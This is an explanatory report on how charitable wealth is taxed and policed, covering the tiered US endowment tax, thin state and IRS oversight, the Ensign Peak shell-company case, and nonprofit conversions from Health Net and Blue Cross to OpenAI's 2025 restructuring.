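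The statute, as published in Counsel Stack's *Excise tax based on investment income of private colleges and universities*, sets three rates:

| Assets per student | Tax rate |
|---|---|
| $500,000 to $750,000 | 1.4% |
| Above $750,000, up to $2 million | 4% |
| Above $2 million | 8% |

Net investment income consists of interest, dividends, rents, royalties and gains on investments sold during the year, minus the costs of earning them. It excludes tuition and gains on investments the university still holds. The 2025 law added interest on student loans and royalties from federally funded research. According to PolicyRisk, the assets and income of related organizations can also count under the law, which directs the Treasury to write rules against avoidance.

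The new rates apply to tax years that begin after December 31, 2025. Most universities start their year on July 1, so their first year under the new rates runs from July 2026 to June 2027. A university facing the 8 percent rate could save $66 million by selling an investment with a $1 billion gain on June 30, 2026 rather than a day later, because the tax on the gain would be $14 million instead of $80 million.

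### What happens at a threshold

Each rate applies to all of a university's net investment income, unlike in personal income tax, where a higher rate applies only to income above the threshold. A small change in assets or enrollment can therefore raise or lower a university's tax bill by tens of millions of dollars.

Take a university with $20.5 billion of assets, 10,000 students and $1 billion of net investment income. It has $2.05 million per student and pays 8 percent. The 8 percent rate applies only above $2 million, so the university needs 250 more students to reach the lower tier:

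| | 10,000 students | 10,250 students |
|---|---|---|
| Assets per student | $2.05 million | $2.00 million |
| Tax rate | 8% | 4% |
| Tax | $80 million | $40 million |

The university saves $40 million a year, or $160,000 for each extra student. If each rate applied only to the income from assets within its tier, the saving would be about $1.3 million.

The university could instead reduce its investments by $500 million before the year ends. It could spend the money on students, but it could also pay off debt or buy buildings for its own use, because the calculation does not subtract debts or count such buildings. Either way, it may not stay in the lower tier for long. If its assets grow by 5 percent the next year, it will need another 513 students.

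### Which universities pay 8 percent

Estimates from August 2025 differ on which universities pay the top rate. *Will Princeton Avoid Endowment Tax by Increasing Financial Aid?* (Connell, 2025) listed Harvard, Yale, Princeton, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Baum listed Princeton, Yale, MIT and possibly Stanford, but not Harvard.

Harvard does expect to pay the 8 percent rate, which comes to about $300 million a year, according to *Harvard's $68 Billion Endowment Faces A $300 Million Tax* (Farrington, 2026). The disagreement probably arose because Harvard used to be close to the threshold. Baum's comparison of endowments puts its assets at just under $2 million per student, about half of Princeton's. Harvard now has about $2.7 million per student.

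Stanford would need more than 30,000 students to bring its $61.5 billion endowment below $2 million per student, far more than it has. Yale and MIT are on both lists, but the IRS does not publish what each university pays. Brown expects to pay 4 percent, according to The Brown Daily Herald (2025).

Princeton has a larger endowment per student than Harvard, but one of its investment officials said at a private event in January 2026 that it would owe no endowment tax because it had fallen below 3,000 tuition-paying students. The student newspaper's account of the event appears in UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026). By contrast, WHYY's *Princeton's president says university will tighten budget because of endowment outlook* reported that the university's rate would rise to 8 percent.

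Princeton fell below the limit by giving more students free tuition. In July 2025, a student columnist calculated that extra aid for about 850 undergraduates could take the university below it. In August, Princeton announced free tuition for most families earning up to $250,000, and its planned aid spending rose from $283 million to $327 million. Estimates of the tax it would otherwise have owed range from about $180 million to $223 million a year. The extra $44 million in aid therefore leaves Princeton at least $136 million a year better off, as long as it stays below the limit.

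Few other universities can copy this. Harvard promises free tuition to families earning less than $200,000, but it has roughly 25,000 students and would have to stop charging almost all of them.

### Budget cuts and other responses

Several universities have cut their budgets since the law passed, but the tax is only one of their reasons. The University of Pennsylvania told its schools to cut certain expenses by 4 percent, on top of an earlier 5 percent cut, although its finances looked better than officials had expected (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Brown's president cited the tax along with cuts in research funding and changes affecting international students.

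The tax explains even less of the cuts at Princeton. Departments there have cut their budgets by 5 to 7 percent since spring 2025 (Bonette, 2026, *Eisgruber Letter Warns University Community of Additional Budget Cuts*). Before the tax became law, the university had already told them to plan for cuts, and its president, Christopher Eisgruber, attributes the further cuts mainly to lower expected endowment returns. *Princeton confirms employee benefit cuts amid far-reaching budget cuts* (The Daily Princetonian, 2026) reported that employees will also pay more for health care and receive smaller retirement contributions from 2027. A month later, Princeton announced a 23.7 percent return and a record endowment of $42.3 billion (The Daily Princetonian, 2026, *Princeton endowment at all time high following 24 percent investment increase*).

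There is little sign so far that universities have sold assets or enrolled more students because of the tax. Harvard sold $1 billion of private equity stakes in spring 2025, according to The Harvard Crimson (2025), but that was before the law passed. Princeton has enlarged its undergraduate classes under a 2016 plan.

### How well the tax limits saving

The tax takes only a small part of a large endowment each year. Harvard's $300 million tax bill is about 0.44 percent of its $68 billion endowment. A $1 billion fund that earns 5 percent a year above inflation, pays out 4 percent and loses 0.44 percent to the tax would grow to $1.32 billion in today's money after 50 years. Without the tax, it would grow to $1.64 billion.

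A board can also protect the fund if it cuts payouts by the amount of the tax. The fund then reaches the same $1.64 billion, and the people the university serves or employs bear the cost. Harvard has moved in this direction by not increasing its payout for the first year of the new tax. Baum suggests that universities may try to build larger endowments because they will need more money to produce the same after-tax income.

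The tax can also make spending more expensive. If a university sells $100 million of shares to pay for scholarships, and half of that is gain, it owes $4 million at the top rate, which it would not owe if it kept the shares. Unlike a business, which can deduct salaries and other running costs from its taxable profits, a university cannot deduct what it spends on teaching from its investment income.

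In *The OBBBA Higher Education Endowment Tax Could Divert Colleges*, Steuerle, Baum and Manny list many ways to avoid the tax. A university can buy shares that pay no dividends, borrow against its endowment instead of selling investments, or encourage donors to hold money for it in trusts or donor-advised funds. These methods reduce the tax without making the university spend more, and the last also makes savings less visible to outsiders.

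Connell reports that the Joint Committee on Taxation estimated the changes would raise only $761 million more over ten years. Based on the roughly $57 million a year that Harvard paid under the old rate, its bill alone would rise by about $2.4 billion over that time. The total is lower partly because dozens of small colleges no longer pay, and the committee may also have expected a good deal of avoidance.

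### Whether poorer students gain or lose

The argument that the tax helps poorer students rests mainly on Princeton. In an essay extracted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* (2026), James Murphy and Ryan Cieslikowski of the student-driven group Class Action argue that the 3,000-student limit gives Princeton a lasting reason to enroll more working- and middle-class students, since it stays under the limit only if most of its students pay no tuition. Other rich universities have also raised the income limits for free tuition, and The EDU Ledger's *As Elite Colleges Race to Offer Free Tuition, Benefits Remain Concentrated* (2026) names the tax as one cause, along with competition and public pressure over prices.

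But Princeton was already free for families earning under $100,000, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Princeton Expands Financial Aid Across Income Spectrum*, so its new aid mainly helped families who earn more. Poorer applicants benefit only if Princeton also admits more of them.

Universities and some tax experts argue that the tax takes money from poorer students. Princeton University's *Why we're standing up* warned that a higher tax would mean less aid for low- and middle-income families. Steuerle and colleagues make the same argument, and the cuts in aid after the 2008 crash show that aid can shrink when endowment income falls. So far, Princeton has protected aid while cutting elsewhere. Its undergraduate aid budget will rise by 5.4 percent to $342 million in 2026–27 (Princeton University (2026)). A university that does pay the tax may find it harder to protect aid. None of the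 tax revenue is reserved for students at poorer colleges.

A tax could reward aid directly, but universities might find ways around that too. In Baum's example, a college with 2,000 students and $80 million of investment income raises tuition from $20,000 to $22,000 and average aid from $4,000 to $6,000. Its aid rises from 10 to 15 percent of its investment income, yet the average student still pays $16,000.

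Murphy and Cieslikowski would instead lower the tax rate, possibly to zero, for universities that enroll more students from the bottom 80 percent by income and give them enough aid to avoid debt. Their tax would apply above $500,000 per student regardless of enrollment, so Princeton could no longer escape it by keeping the number of tuition-paying students below 3,000.

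## Who can hold a charity to account, and the case of Ensign Peak

Taxes and payout rules apply to whole classes of charities. If one charity hoards or misuses its money, someone has to notice and have the legal power to act. In the United States few people have that power, and those who do have small staffs. Churches face even less scrutiny than other charities, and one church kept tens of billions of dollars in shares out of public view for almost twenty years.

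### Who can go to court

The state attorney general is the main official who holds charities to account. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016) traces this role to fifteenth-century England, where courts began to enforce trusts that benefited the community and the attorney general brought the cases for the Crown. In 1844 the US Supreme Court held that American courts could enforce charitable trusts even without a state statute about them. Today an attorney general can ask a court to dissolve a charity, make its managers repay money, or bar them from running another one.

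The attorney general acts for the public because no individual has a clear claim. The beneficiaries of a homeless shelter are whoever may need a bed, now or in fifty years, and none of them is entitled to a definite share of its money. Courts therefore generally don't let them sue over how the shelter spends or saves. Taxpayers generally can't sue either, although they subsidize the shelter. The usual justification is that if anyone could sue a charity, legal fees would use up money meant for its work.

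Donors have only slightly more power. Under the common law, a donor can enforce the terms of a charitable trust only if she reserved that right when she made the gift. The standard text of the Uniform Trust Code, which 30 states had enacted by 2016, also lets the person who set up a charitable trust sue to enforce it, but this does not help donors to charities organized as corporations, as most large ones are. Even a donor who wins may not get the money back, because when a charity can no longer use a gift as the donor intended, courts normally redirect it to a similar purpose.

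A trustee can sue the other trustees, but she would usually be challenging decisions she took part in. Boards often choose their own members, so a trustee who objects loudly may also soon lose her seat.

The IRS can examine a charity without anyone's permission, but its powers suit some problems better than others. It can tax excessive pay and penalize a private foundation for missing its minimum payout. Public charities have no minimum payout. If the IRS concludes that one is no longer pursuing its purpose, the agency's main remedy is to revoke the charity's tax exemption, which also ends the tax deduction for donors. Revocation, like the Canadian tax agency's power to cancel a charity's registration, is a drastic response to a charity that merely saves too much.

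### Why saving is hard to challenge

Trustees break the law if they take a charity's money for themselves, but usually not if they vote to save too much, because state law leaves saving to the board's prudent judgment. A critic would have to show that the board acted imprudently or in bad faith, and almost any board can cite an investment policy, a forecast of hard times or a plan for a new building.

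Attorneys general mostly pursue matters other than excessive saving. Lott's team interviewed officials at 39 state offices, and 62 percent of them named fundraising abuses as a common area of enforcement. Governance and the enforcement of trusts came next, at 36 percent each. A case about excessive saving could fall under either of these, but the survey had no separate category for it. Many states require charities to notify the attorney general of mergers, closures or large sales of assets, such as when a nonprofit becomes a business, but not of growth in their wealth.

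Officials also have a reason to go easy on charities. They are supposed to protect charitable assets as well as enforce the law, and a public accusation can leave a charity with less by frightening off donors. Lott and colleagues think this may help explain why states often settle minor violations informally. It may also partly explain why Fisman and Hubbard found no clear link between an attorney general's powers and the size of endowments.

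### How many people do the checking

The 2016 survey, which used data from 2013 and 2014, is still the best count of state charity regulators. It found about 355 lawyers and other staff overseeing charities in 48 states and territories. Fifteen of these jurisdictions had less than one full-time post, and only nine had ten or more. Someone who oversees charities part-time in a consumer protection office is unlikely to investigate a university's reserves.

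More than half of the offices said their staff had stayed the same size since 2008. The Urban Institute's *Regulation of Nonprofits and Philanthropy Project*, which grew out of this work, lists a compendium of state laws updated in 2019 but no newer staff count. A follow-up brief from the institute found that offices with more staff did a wider range of enforcement and outreach.

Better figures exist for the IRS, thanks to the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, known as TIGTA. According to TIGTA's *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026), the unit for exempt organizations oversees about 1.9 million entities. The first row below covers that unit and the second covers the whole division, which also deals with pension plans and governments:

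| Fiscal year | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, exempt organizations unit | 550 | 541 | 496 | 646 | 868 |
| Compliance checks, whole division | 13,349 | 6,120 | 4,571 | 5,954 | 4,622 |
| Exemptions revoked after an examination | 94 | 53 | 141 | 87 | 44 |

Even in 2025 the unit had only one employee for about 2,200 organizations, and it also had to handle more than 142,000 new applications for exempt status. The IRS automatically revoked nearly 57,000 exemptions that year, but only because those organizations had failed to file a return for three years in a row, so the rule does not affect a charity that hoards money but files on time.

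The staff figures for 2025 are also out of date, because they include people who had accepted an offer to resign but were still on the payroll. The whole division lost 723 employees, about 32 percent, between January 2025 and January 2026. If nobody has replaced them, about 1,450 remain, fewer than in 2021. TIGTA reported that the division's unfinished compliance checks would go to "the remaining four employees".

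The IRS rarely examines charities' tax returns. In fiscal 2024 it examined 666 returns in the Form 990 series, the main annual return for nonprofits, down from 1,020 the year before, according to MinistryWatch. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2026) calculated from IRS data that examinations of these returns rose by 33 percent in fiscal 2025, which would bring the number to about 890. Exempt organizations file roughly 1.5 million information returns a year, so at that rate the IRS examines about one in 1,700.

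Fox Rothschild called the increase shocking and connected it to the Trump administration's stated interest in exempt organizations. TIGTA instead attributes it to staff hired in 2024 and 2025 who began finishing cases. The increase started from a very low base. Judging by the firm's yearly figures, examinations in 2025 were still about a third below their 2021 level and two-thirds below their 2016 level. If many of the new staff have since left, the increase may not last.

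Hospitals are the only public charities that the IRS must review regularly, at least once every three years. Agents do this without contacting the hospital, using its tax return and public sources to answer a list of questions. In 2023 the IRS shortened the list from 207 questions to 17. Agents referred 73 hospitals for examination in 2021 and none in 2023. The IRS says hospitals have become better at complying, but a shorter questionnaire would also turn up fewer problems. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration had also found 142 hospitals that the IRS should have reviewed but had missed, and it blamed the vague definition of community benefit for making the reviews difficult.

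### The threat to Harvard's exemption

Because the IRS can examine so few organizations, who chooses them matters a great deal. Officials could use the same powers to punish charities whose views they dislike, and in 2025 the president openly threatened to do so.

On April 11, 2025, the Trump administration sent Harvard a list of demands. It wanted federal oversight of hiring, admissions and student discipline, and changes to the university's governance, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Weathers a Year of Turmoil* (2026). Harvard refused three days later. The next day, President Trump suggested on social media that the university should lose its tax exemption, and his administration reportedly asked the IRS that month to revoke it (The Hill's *Trump says he’ll strip Harvard of tax-exempt status*). On May 2 he wrote that the government would take away the exemption and added, "It's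 what they deserve!" The dispute was about antisemitism, diversity programs and control of the university, and had little to do with how much Harvard had saved.

Harvard replied that there was "no legal basis" for revoking its tax exemption, Patel and Yoon reported in The Harvard Crimson. Federal law bars the president from asking the IRS to start or stop an investigation of a particular taxpayer (Time, 2025). According to Steptoe & Johnson's *Can the IRS Revoke a University’s Tax-Exempt Status Overnight?*, the IRS must examine an organization and give it a chance to respond before revoking its exemption, and the organization then has 90 days to challenge a final decision in court.

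The closest precedent is the case of Bob Jones University, a Christian college whose exemption the IRS revoked in 1976 for racial discrimination. The Supreme Court upheld the decision seven years later, in 1983, by eight votes to one, ruling that such discrimination violated "fundamental national public policy" (Michigan Public's *History shows revoking Harvard's tax status won't be easy* (2025)). Larry Zelenak, a law professor at Duke University, thought the administration might use this ruling to argue that Harvard had discriminated against Jewish students. Because "public policy" is a vague phrase, the ruling could also help a later government act against charities for other reasons.

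Harvard was still tax-exempt on May 21, 2025, according to Steptoe & Johnson. In the autumn of 2026 it was planning to pay the 8 percent endowment tax, which suggests that its exemption was never revoked.

After the threat against one university, the IRS proposed a general rule in September 2026 that would end the exemption of private schools whose diversity policies favor students by race. Up to 18,000 schools could lose their exemption, according to Law360's *IRS Moves To Strip Schools' Tax Exemptions Over DEI Policies*. The proposal covers admissions, scholarships and facilities (PBS News' *Trump administration pushes to remove tax exemption for private colleges* (2026)). A published rule is less arbitrary than a threat against a single opponent, and schools can contest it in advance, but this one wouldn't make any of them spend more of their savings.

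The procedures that protected Harvard would also protect a charity that really was hoarding. Making revocation quicker would help an honest regulator and a vindictive one equally. Even a failed threat can do damage, because the IRS can revoke an exemption retroactively, and revocation can make a charity's tax-exempt bonds taxable. Harvard could afford to fight, but Fox Rothschild points out that most smaller organizations could not.

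### How Ensign Peak's fund grew

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, widely known as the Mormon church, asks its members to tithe, or give a tenth of their income. In 1997 the church created Ensign Peak Advisors, a nonprofit corporation in Utah, to invest its unspent money. Ensign Peak has no shareholders or members. Its trustees are the church's Presiding Bishopric, the leaders who look after the church's finances and property, and Ensign Peak's managing director, whom the church's highest leaders appoint.

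The fund began with about $7 billion, according to the *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2023) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. It grew from surplus tithing, its own returns and the assets of related church bodies. The church does not publish the fund's total size. The Widow's Mite Report, an independent project that tracks the church's finances, put the church's investment reserves at about $206 billion at the end of 2024, up from $157 billion about two years earlier (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2025).

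Investment returns alone probably don't explain this growth. If the original $7 billion had earned 9 percent a year for 27 years with nothing added, it would have reached about $72 billion. The two figures may not cover exactly the same assets, but if the estimate is roughly right, the church must have kept adding large amounts of money or earned exceptional returns.

In 2019 David Nielsen, a former Ensign Peak manager, complained to the IRS. He alleged that the fund had grown to about $100 billion without paying for any charitable work, and that it had put money into commercial ventures, including City Creek, a shopping development in Salt Lake City. Tax confidentiality rules bar the IRS from disclosing what it did with the complaint.

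Outsiders could do little to check his claims. Churches don't have to publish the yearly tax return that other large charities do, and neither do their "integrated auxiliaries", organizations closely tied to a church and mostly funded by it. The church set up Ensign Peak as one of these. Churches also don't need IRS approval to be tax-exempt. State oversight added little. In the 2016 survey, only 13 percent of jurisdictions required religious organizations to register, and about 60 percent of the offices did not regulate them at all.

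### The shell companies

One disclosure rule did apply to Ensign Peak. Any investment manager with discretion over at least $100 million of shares traded on US exchanges must list them every quarter on a public SEC filing called Form 13F. The rule exists to inform the markets, not to regulate charities. Ensign Peak's managers knew about it by 1998 and told the church's leaders, but the church feared "negative consequences" if people saw how large the portfolio was.

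The SEC's order describes what they did instead:

- In 2001 the church created a trust and a company to file the forms. The company had an address in California but did no business there.
- In 2005 the church learned that someone might recognize the person who signed the forms, because a public directory listed that person as a church employee. Its leaders approved a new company, with more care to keep Wall Street and the media from connecting it to Ensign Peak.
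- From 2011 Ensign Peak split the portfolio among more companies, because a single large filing might attract attention. By the end of 2015 it had twelve nearly identical ones.

"Business managers" in Salt Lake City, many of them church employees, signed the forms. Ensign Peak chose people with common names and little presence on social media, and often gave them only the signature page. Each company had a local phone number that went straight to voicemail. A senior manager told one business manager to pass on any messages from regulators and delete the rest. According to the forms, each company made its own investment decisions, but Ensign Peak made all of them.

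The church's auditors reviewed the arrangement in 2014 and 2017 and warned that the SEC might object to it, but recommended no specific changes. In 2018 a website connected the companies to the church and put their combined holdings at about $32 billion. Two business managers then resigned because they were uneasy about what they had been asked to do, and Ensign Peak replaced them. Ensign Peak first filed under its own name in February 2020, reporting shares worth $37.8 billion.

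The internal auditors saw the problem and two employees quit, but nobody inside the organization, which had no owners, had both the power and the wish to stop it. The practice ended only after outsiders had pieced the filings together and the SEC had raised concerns.

### What the SEC found unlawful

In February 2023 the SEC fined Ensign Peak $4 million and the church $1 million. Its enforcement director said they had gone "to great lengths" to avoid disclosure (Fortune (2023)). Both settled without admitting or denying the findings. The church said it had cooperated since the SEC raised the issue in 2019, according to JURIST's *US financial regulator orders Mormon church to pay $1M penalty* (2023). Together, the fines came to about 0.013 percent of the value of the shares in Ensign Peak's first filing.

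The violations concerned only the forms. Ensign Peak had failed to file them in its own name and had filed false ones in the names of the shell companies, and the church had caused it to do so. The SEC did not rule on whether the fund was too large, whether the church had misled its donors, or whether either organization should lose its tax exemption, because those questions are outside its authority. If the church had filed accurate forms from the start, it could have built the same fund without breaking this law.

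The filings also show only part of the money. According to FOX 13, Ensign Peak reported $53.7 billion after the first quarter of 2026, about a quarter of the estimated total for 2024. The rest is still known only from outside estimates.

### The lawsuits over tithing

Members and former members who objected to the fund had no general right to make the church spend it. They sued for fraud instead, arguing that the church had obtained their donations by deceiving them. They lost every major case, each for a different reason:

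| Case | Main claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Huntsman, Ninth Circuit, January 2025 | The church lied about using tithing for City Creek | No reasonable juror could find that it misrepresented the source of the money |
| Gaddy, Tenth Circuit, August 2025 | The church lied about its history and its use of tithing | Courts may not judge the religious claims, and the plaintiffs did not show that the tithing claims caused their losses |
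| Chappell and others, Tenth Circuit, August 2026 | The church misused donations and concealed it | The plaintiffs sued too late |

James Huntsman sued the church to recover millions of dollars in donations. His case came closest to the question of how the church used its money, but the judges only had to decide whether its statements about City Creek were false. The distinction between tithing and the returns on invested tithing mattered a great deal because the church had said it would not use tithing for the project, and it maintained that the money came from investment earnings.

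The second case, the Tenth Circuit's *Gaddy v. Corporation of the President* (2025), failed partly because of the church autonomy doctrine, which keeps courts out of disputes over religious teaching (ReligiousLiberty.TV's *Tenth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of RICO Suit Against LDS Church* (2025)). The plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and in April 2026 it turned down a major tithing case, apparently this one.

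The latest ruling came on August 31, 2026. Nine people had sued to recover hundreds of thousands of dollars they had given over a quarter of a century. A district judge found that they had missed the legal deadline because they should have known the relevant facts more than three years before they sued, and all three appeal judges agreed (KSL's *Church wins unanimous federal ruling in tithing case appeal* (2026)). Semerad (2026), in *Court dismisses another LDS tithing case*, wrote that the decision rules out future suits based on the whistleblower's allegations.

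The first three plaintiffs sued in October 2023, so under this ruling the time limit on their claims had started running by October 2020 at the latest. The SEC did not publish its account of the shell companies until February 2023. A donor who waited for an official finding before hiring a lawyer would have had at most eight months left to sue, and possibly none.

These cases were about what the church told its donors. The courts did not have to consider whether it saves too much, and none of them approved the size of the fund.

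### The church's defense

The church calls the money its reserves and presents saving as ordinary prudence. Its spokesman, Sam Penrod, said after the district court's ruling that senior leaders ensure donations are "carefully used and wisely managed". There is a reasonable case for a large reserve. The church had more than 30,000 congregations in 160 countries at the time of the SEC's order, and it depends heavily on donations, which would shrink in a long recession. A church that expects to last for centuries may also want to prepare for worse crises.

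Members also know more about the portfolio now, because it has been in the news since 2019. Those who still tithe presumably accept it or at least tolerate it, and some may be proud of it. But tithing is a religious duty, so a member who dislikes the fund can't switch to another organization as easily as a donor to a food bank could.

The size of the reserves is harder to defend. The Salt Lake Tribune reported that estimated earnings on them now exceed the church's yearly costs. If so, the church could stop collecting tithing and operate as before for as long as its investments did well. Harvard couldn't come close to running on its endowment's earnings alone. The church's reserves gained an estimated $23.5 billion in 2024. If its yearly costs were lower than that, the fund could cover them for roughly nine years with no donations or investment returns. Only an extraordinary disaster would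 require that much, although the church may have commitments or plans for growth that outsiders don't know about. It publishes neither a full budget nor a target for its reserves, so outsiders can't tell how much would be enough.

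## What happens to the assets when a nonprofit becomes a business

When a company is sold, its shareholders divide the price, but a nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody has a right to the price when it is sold or turns itself into a business, even though it may be worth billions. Its managers are well placed to take some of that wealth because they know better than outsiders what the organization is worth and often expect to run it afterwards.

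### Keeping the value in charity

The ban on paying surplus to insiders would mean little if they could buy the whole organization cheaply. The usual legal answer is that its full value must stay in charitable use. Sullivan, in *Foundation*, explains that a health plan converting in California had to set up one or more charities equal in value to the old nonprofit. A conversion typically goes like this:

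1. The nonprofit notifies the attorney general or another regulator, who can object or set conditions. For California health plans in the 1990s, this was the state's Department of Corporations.
2. The nonprofit, the regulator or their advisers estimate what the organization is worth.
3. The new business pays that amount in cash, in its own shares, or in both.
4. A charity, often a new foundation, receives the payment.

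If a nonprofit is valued too low when it becomes a business, the buyers keep the difference. Taking shares instead of cash partly protects the charity that receives the proceeds. Suppose a nonprofit worth $300 million is valued at $100 million. A charity that takes cash gets $100 million, but one that takes 80 percent of the shares gets a stake worth $240 million.

### Health Net's managers and their $1.5 million

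Health Net, a nonprofit health maintenance organization (HMO), an insurer that provides care through its own network of doctors and hospitals, had about 850,000 members in 1991 and a real reason to become a business. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Net’s Plan to Shed Nonprofit Status Under Fire*, losses of $60 million in 1987 and 1988 had used up two-thirds of its cash, and as a nonprofit it could not sell shares to rebuild its reserves.

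Under the conversion plan, 32 managers would gain control of Health Net. The Los Angeles Times' *Buyout Team Resists Offers for Health Net* put the price at $108 million. The managers would pay $1.5 million, and Health Net itself would pay the rest over 15 years. In equal installments, that would have been about $7 million a year, compared with the $42.6 million Health Net had earned the year before.

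Outsiders soon offered more for Health Net. Shamrock bid $200 million, and Humana, a hospital company, offered a similar amount (Los Angeles Times, 1991). By November Health Net claimed to be worth $127 million, but its managers still planned to buy it for $1.5 million, according to another Los Angeles Times report (1991). According to Grantmakers In Health, Health Net converted in 1992 in a transaction that created the California Wellness Foundation and was initially worth about $350 million.

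The table shows what the managers would have gained under their original plan, depending on what Health Net was really worth:

| Estimate of Health Net's value | Amount | Years of profit | Managers' gain at a price of $108 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers' plan | $108 million | 2.5 | None |
| Health Net's later claim | $127 million | 3.0 | $19 million |
| Rival bids | About $200 million | 4.7 | $92 million |
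| The 1992 transaction | About $350 million | 8.2 | $242 million |

These gains are on a $1.5 million investment and leave out the benefit of paying over 15 years. Health Net may have become more valuable between 1991 and 1992, so the last row could overstate the original discount, but the rival bids came within weeks of the managers' plan becoming public.

Later mergers raised the value of the transaction to more than $1 billion. Even $350 million may have been too low, or the business may simply have grown. The foundation shared in the increase, apparently because it had kept a stake.

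### Blue Cross of California

Blue Cross of California, a much larger nonprofit insurer, became a business in stages. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), it put most of its operations into a subsidiary, WellPoint, and planned to sell about 18 percent of WellPoint's shares to the public. Blue Cross remained a nonprofit and kept about 80 percent.

Blue Cross of California first proposed giving $100 million to a charitable foundation. The state's corporations commissioner refused and hired independent consultants to value the company, according to Consumer Reports (2013), whose publisher had campaigned against conversions that gave too little to charity. Blue Cross eventually agreed to give up all its assets, more than $3.2 billion in cash and shares. In 1996 the money went to two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation.

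Unlike Health Net's critics, the commissioner could point to a market price. WellPoint's shares traded on the stock market, so anyone could multiply the share price by the number of shares Blue Cross held. The stake was worth billions, which made $100 million hard to defend as a fair price.

The $3.2 billion may not have been the highest price available. Blue Cross's directors had turned down a rival insurer's $4.8 billion offer for WellPoint, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Giants' Deal Off*. Eighty percent of that would have been $3.84 billion, but the bid ended too early to show whether the rival could have paid it.

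According to Governing, WellPoint's general counsel later said that "the charitable interests were the beneficiaries of our good performance". Good management probably raised the price. But the managers had built the business with a nonprofit's money, and good performance earns a manager a salary rather than a share of the organization.

### States that let the money go

Other states got far less. Colorado's Blue Cross plan took over Nevada's in 1996, and Nevada's regulators, one of them a former Blue Cross employee, did not appraise the plan before its assets left the state. *Governing* reported that Nevada received only $1.5 million, for a children's health foundation.

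A 1995 Georgia law at first let the state's plan convert without endowing a foundation. The American Prospect predicted that executives and investors would gain hundreds of millions of dollars.

*The curious conversion of Empire Blue Cross* describes how New York's state government took the insurer's assets and used them to subsidize health care institutions and repay political obligations. According to an opinion piece in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, only 5 percent was to go to a foundation, and the governor and legislature appointed its board. A high valuation therefore does not guarantee that an independent charity gets the money.

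### What the new foundations did

The USC Center on Philanthropy and Public Policy's *Health Philanthropy* counted more than 20 foundations created by conversions in California. They held over $7 billion, more than half the assets of all such foundations in the country.

Most of the new foundations defined health broadly and paid for work against teenage pregnancy, drug abuse, smoking and violence, according to Managed Care's *Health Plan Foundations*. Some also paid for care directly. A foundation in Indianapolis with $30 million in assets spent $6 million on nurse practitioners and physician assistants for 74 elementary schools. The California HealthCare Foundation authorized $35 million in grants in its first year, including up to $15 million for older people with special needs (Relias Media's *New CA foundation authorized $35 million in program grants*).

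These records show spending, but they don't show whether Californians became healthier. The foundations have also kept much of the money. The California Endowment still has more than $3 billion. It is subject to the 5 percent payout rule, which never applied to the nonprofit insurer. The rule doesn't apply to the California HealthCare Foundation, which has a different tax status.

### OpenAI's restructuring in 2025

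OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, which it controlled, to raise money. Investors' profits were capped, and any profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the for-profit subsidiary and make the nonprofit a separate grant-making charity. Opponents petitioned California's attorney general, and Delaware's attorney general also pressed for changes. The final restructuring, completed on October 28, 2025, turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

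According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, or about 17 percent a year. OpenAI has not published how many shares the foundation could get.

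The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. These powers come from a special class of shares, so the foundation could apparently keep them even if it sold some of its ordinary shares. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any year. If each ordinary share carries one vote, holders of about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to agree to remove a director the foundation wanted to keep.

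### The attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, so that state's attorney general acted for its beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The main conditions in Delaware's statement and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) were:

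- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of an AI model.
- The committee's chair sits only on the foundation's board, and a second director must do the same within a year.
- The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
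- The foundation must give the attorneys general notice before it agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission. California requires 21 days.

California can also hire experts to review such changes and bill the foundation for them, which helps an office with few staff.

Delaware and California handled the price differently. Delaware hired its own financial adviser but did not include a valuation in its announcement. In its agreement, California relied on OpenAI's own statement that the terms were fair to the nonprofit, although it had paid for an independent valuation in the Blue Cross case.

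### Whether the nonprofit gave up too much

OpenAI's deal is harder to judge than a sale because the nonprofit exchanged one set of rights for another. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), published by a campaign that opposed the plan, says the nonprofit had held about 2 percent of the equity as well as the right to profits above the caps. OpenAI has not disclosed the caps in detail, so outsiders cannot calculate what that right was worth.

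A hypothetical example shows why it matters. Suppose investors' capped claims came to $1 trillion. Leave out the nonprofit's old 2 percent, the warrant and any new shares the company issues:

| Total eventually paid to owners | Nonprofit's part, old terms | Nonprofit's part, new terms |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

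In this example, the nonprofit does better under the new terms if payments stay below about $1.35 trillion, and much worse if OpenAI becomes enormously profitable, which is the case the caps were meant for. The warrant returns some of the loss, but nobody outside the company can say how much. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi doubted that the company would ever honor the warrant.

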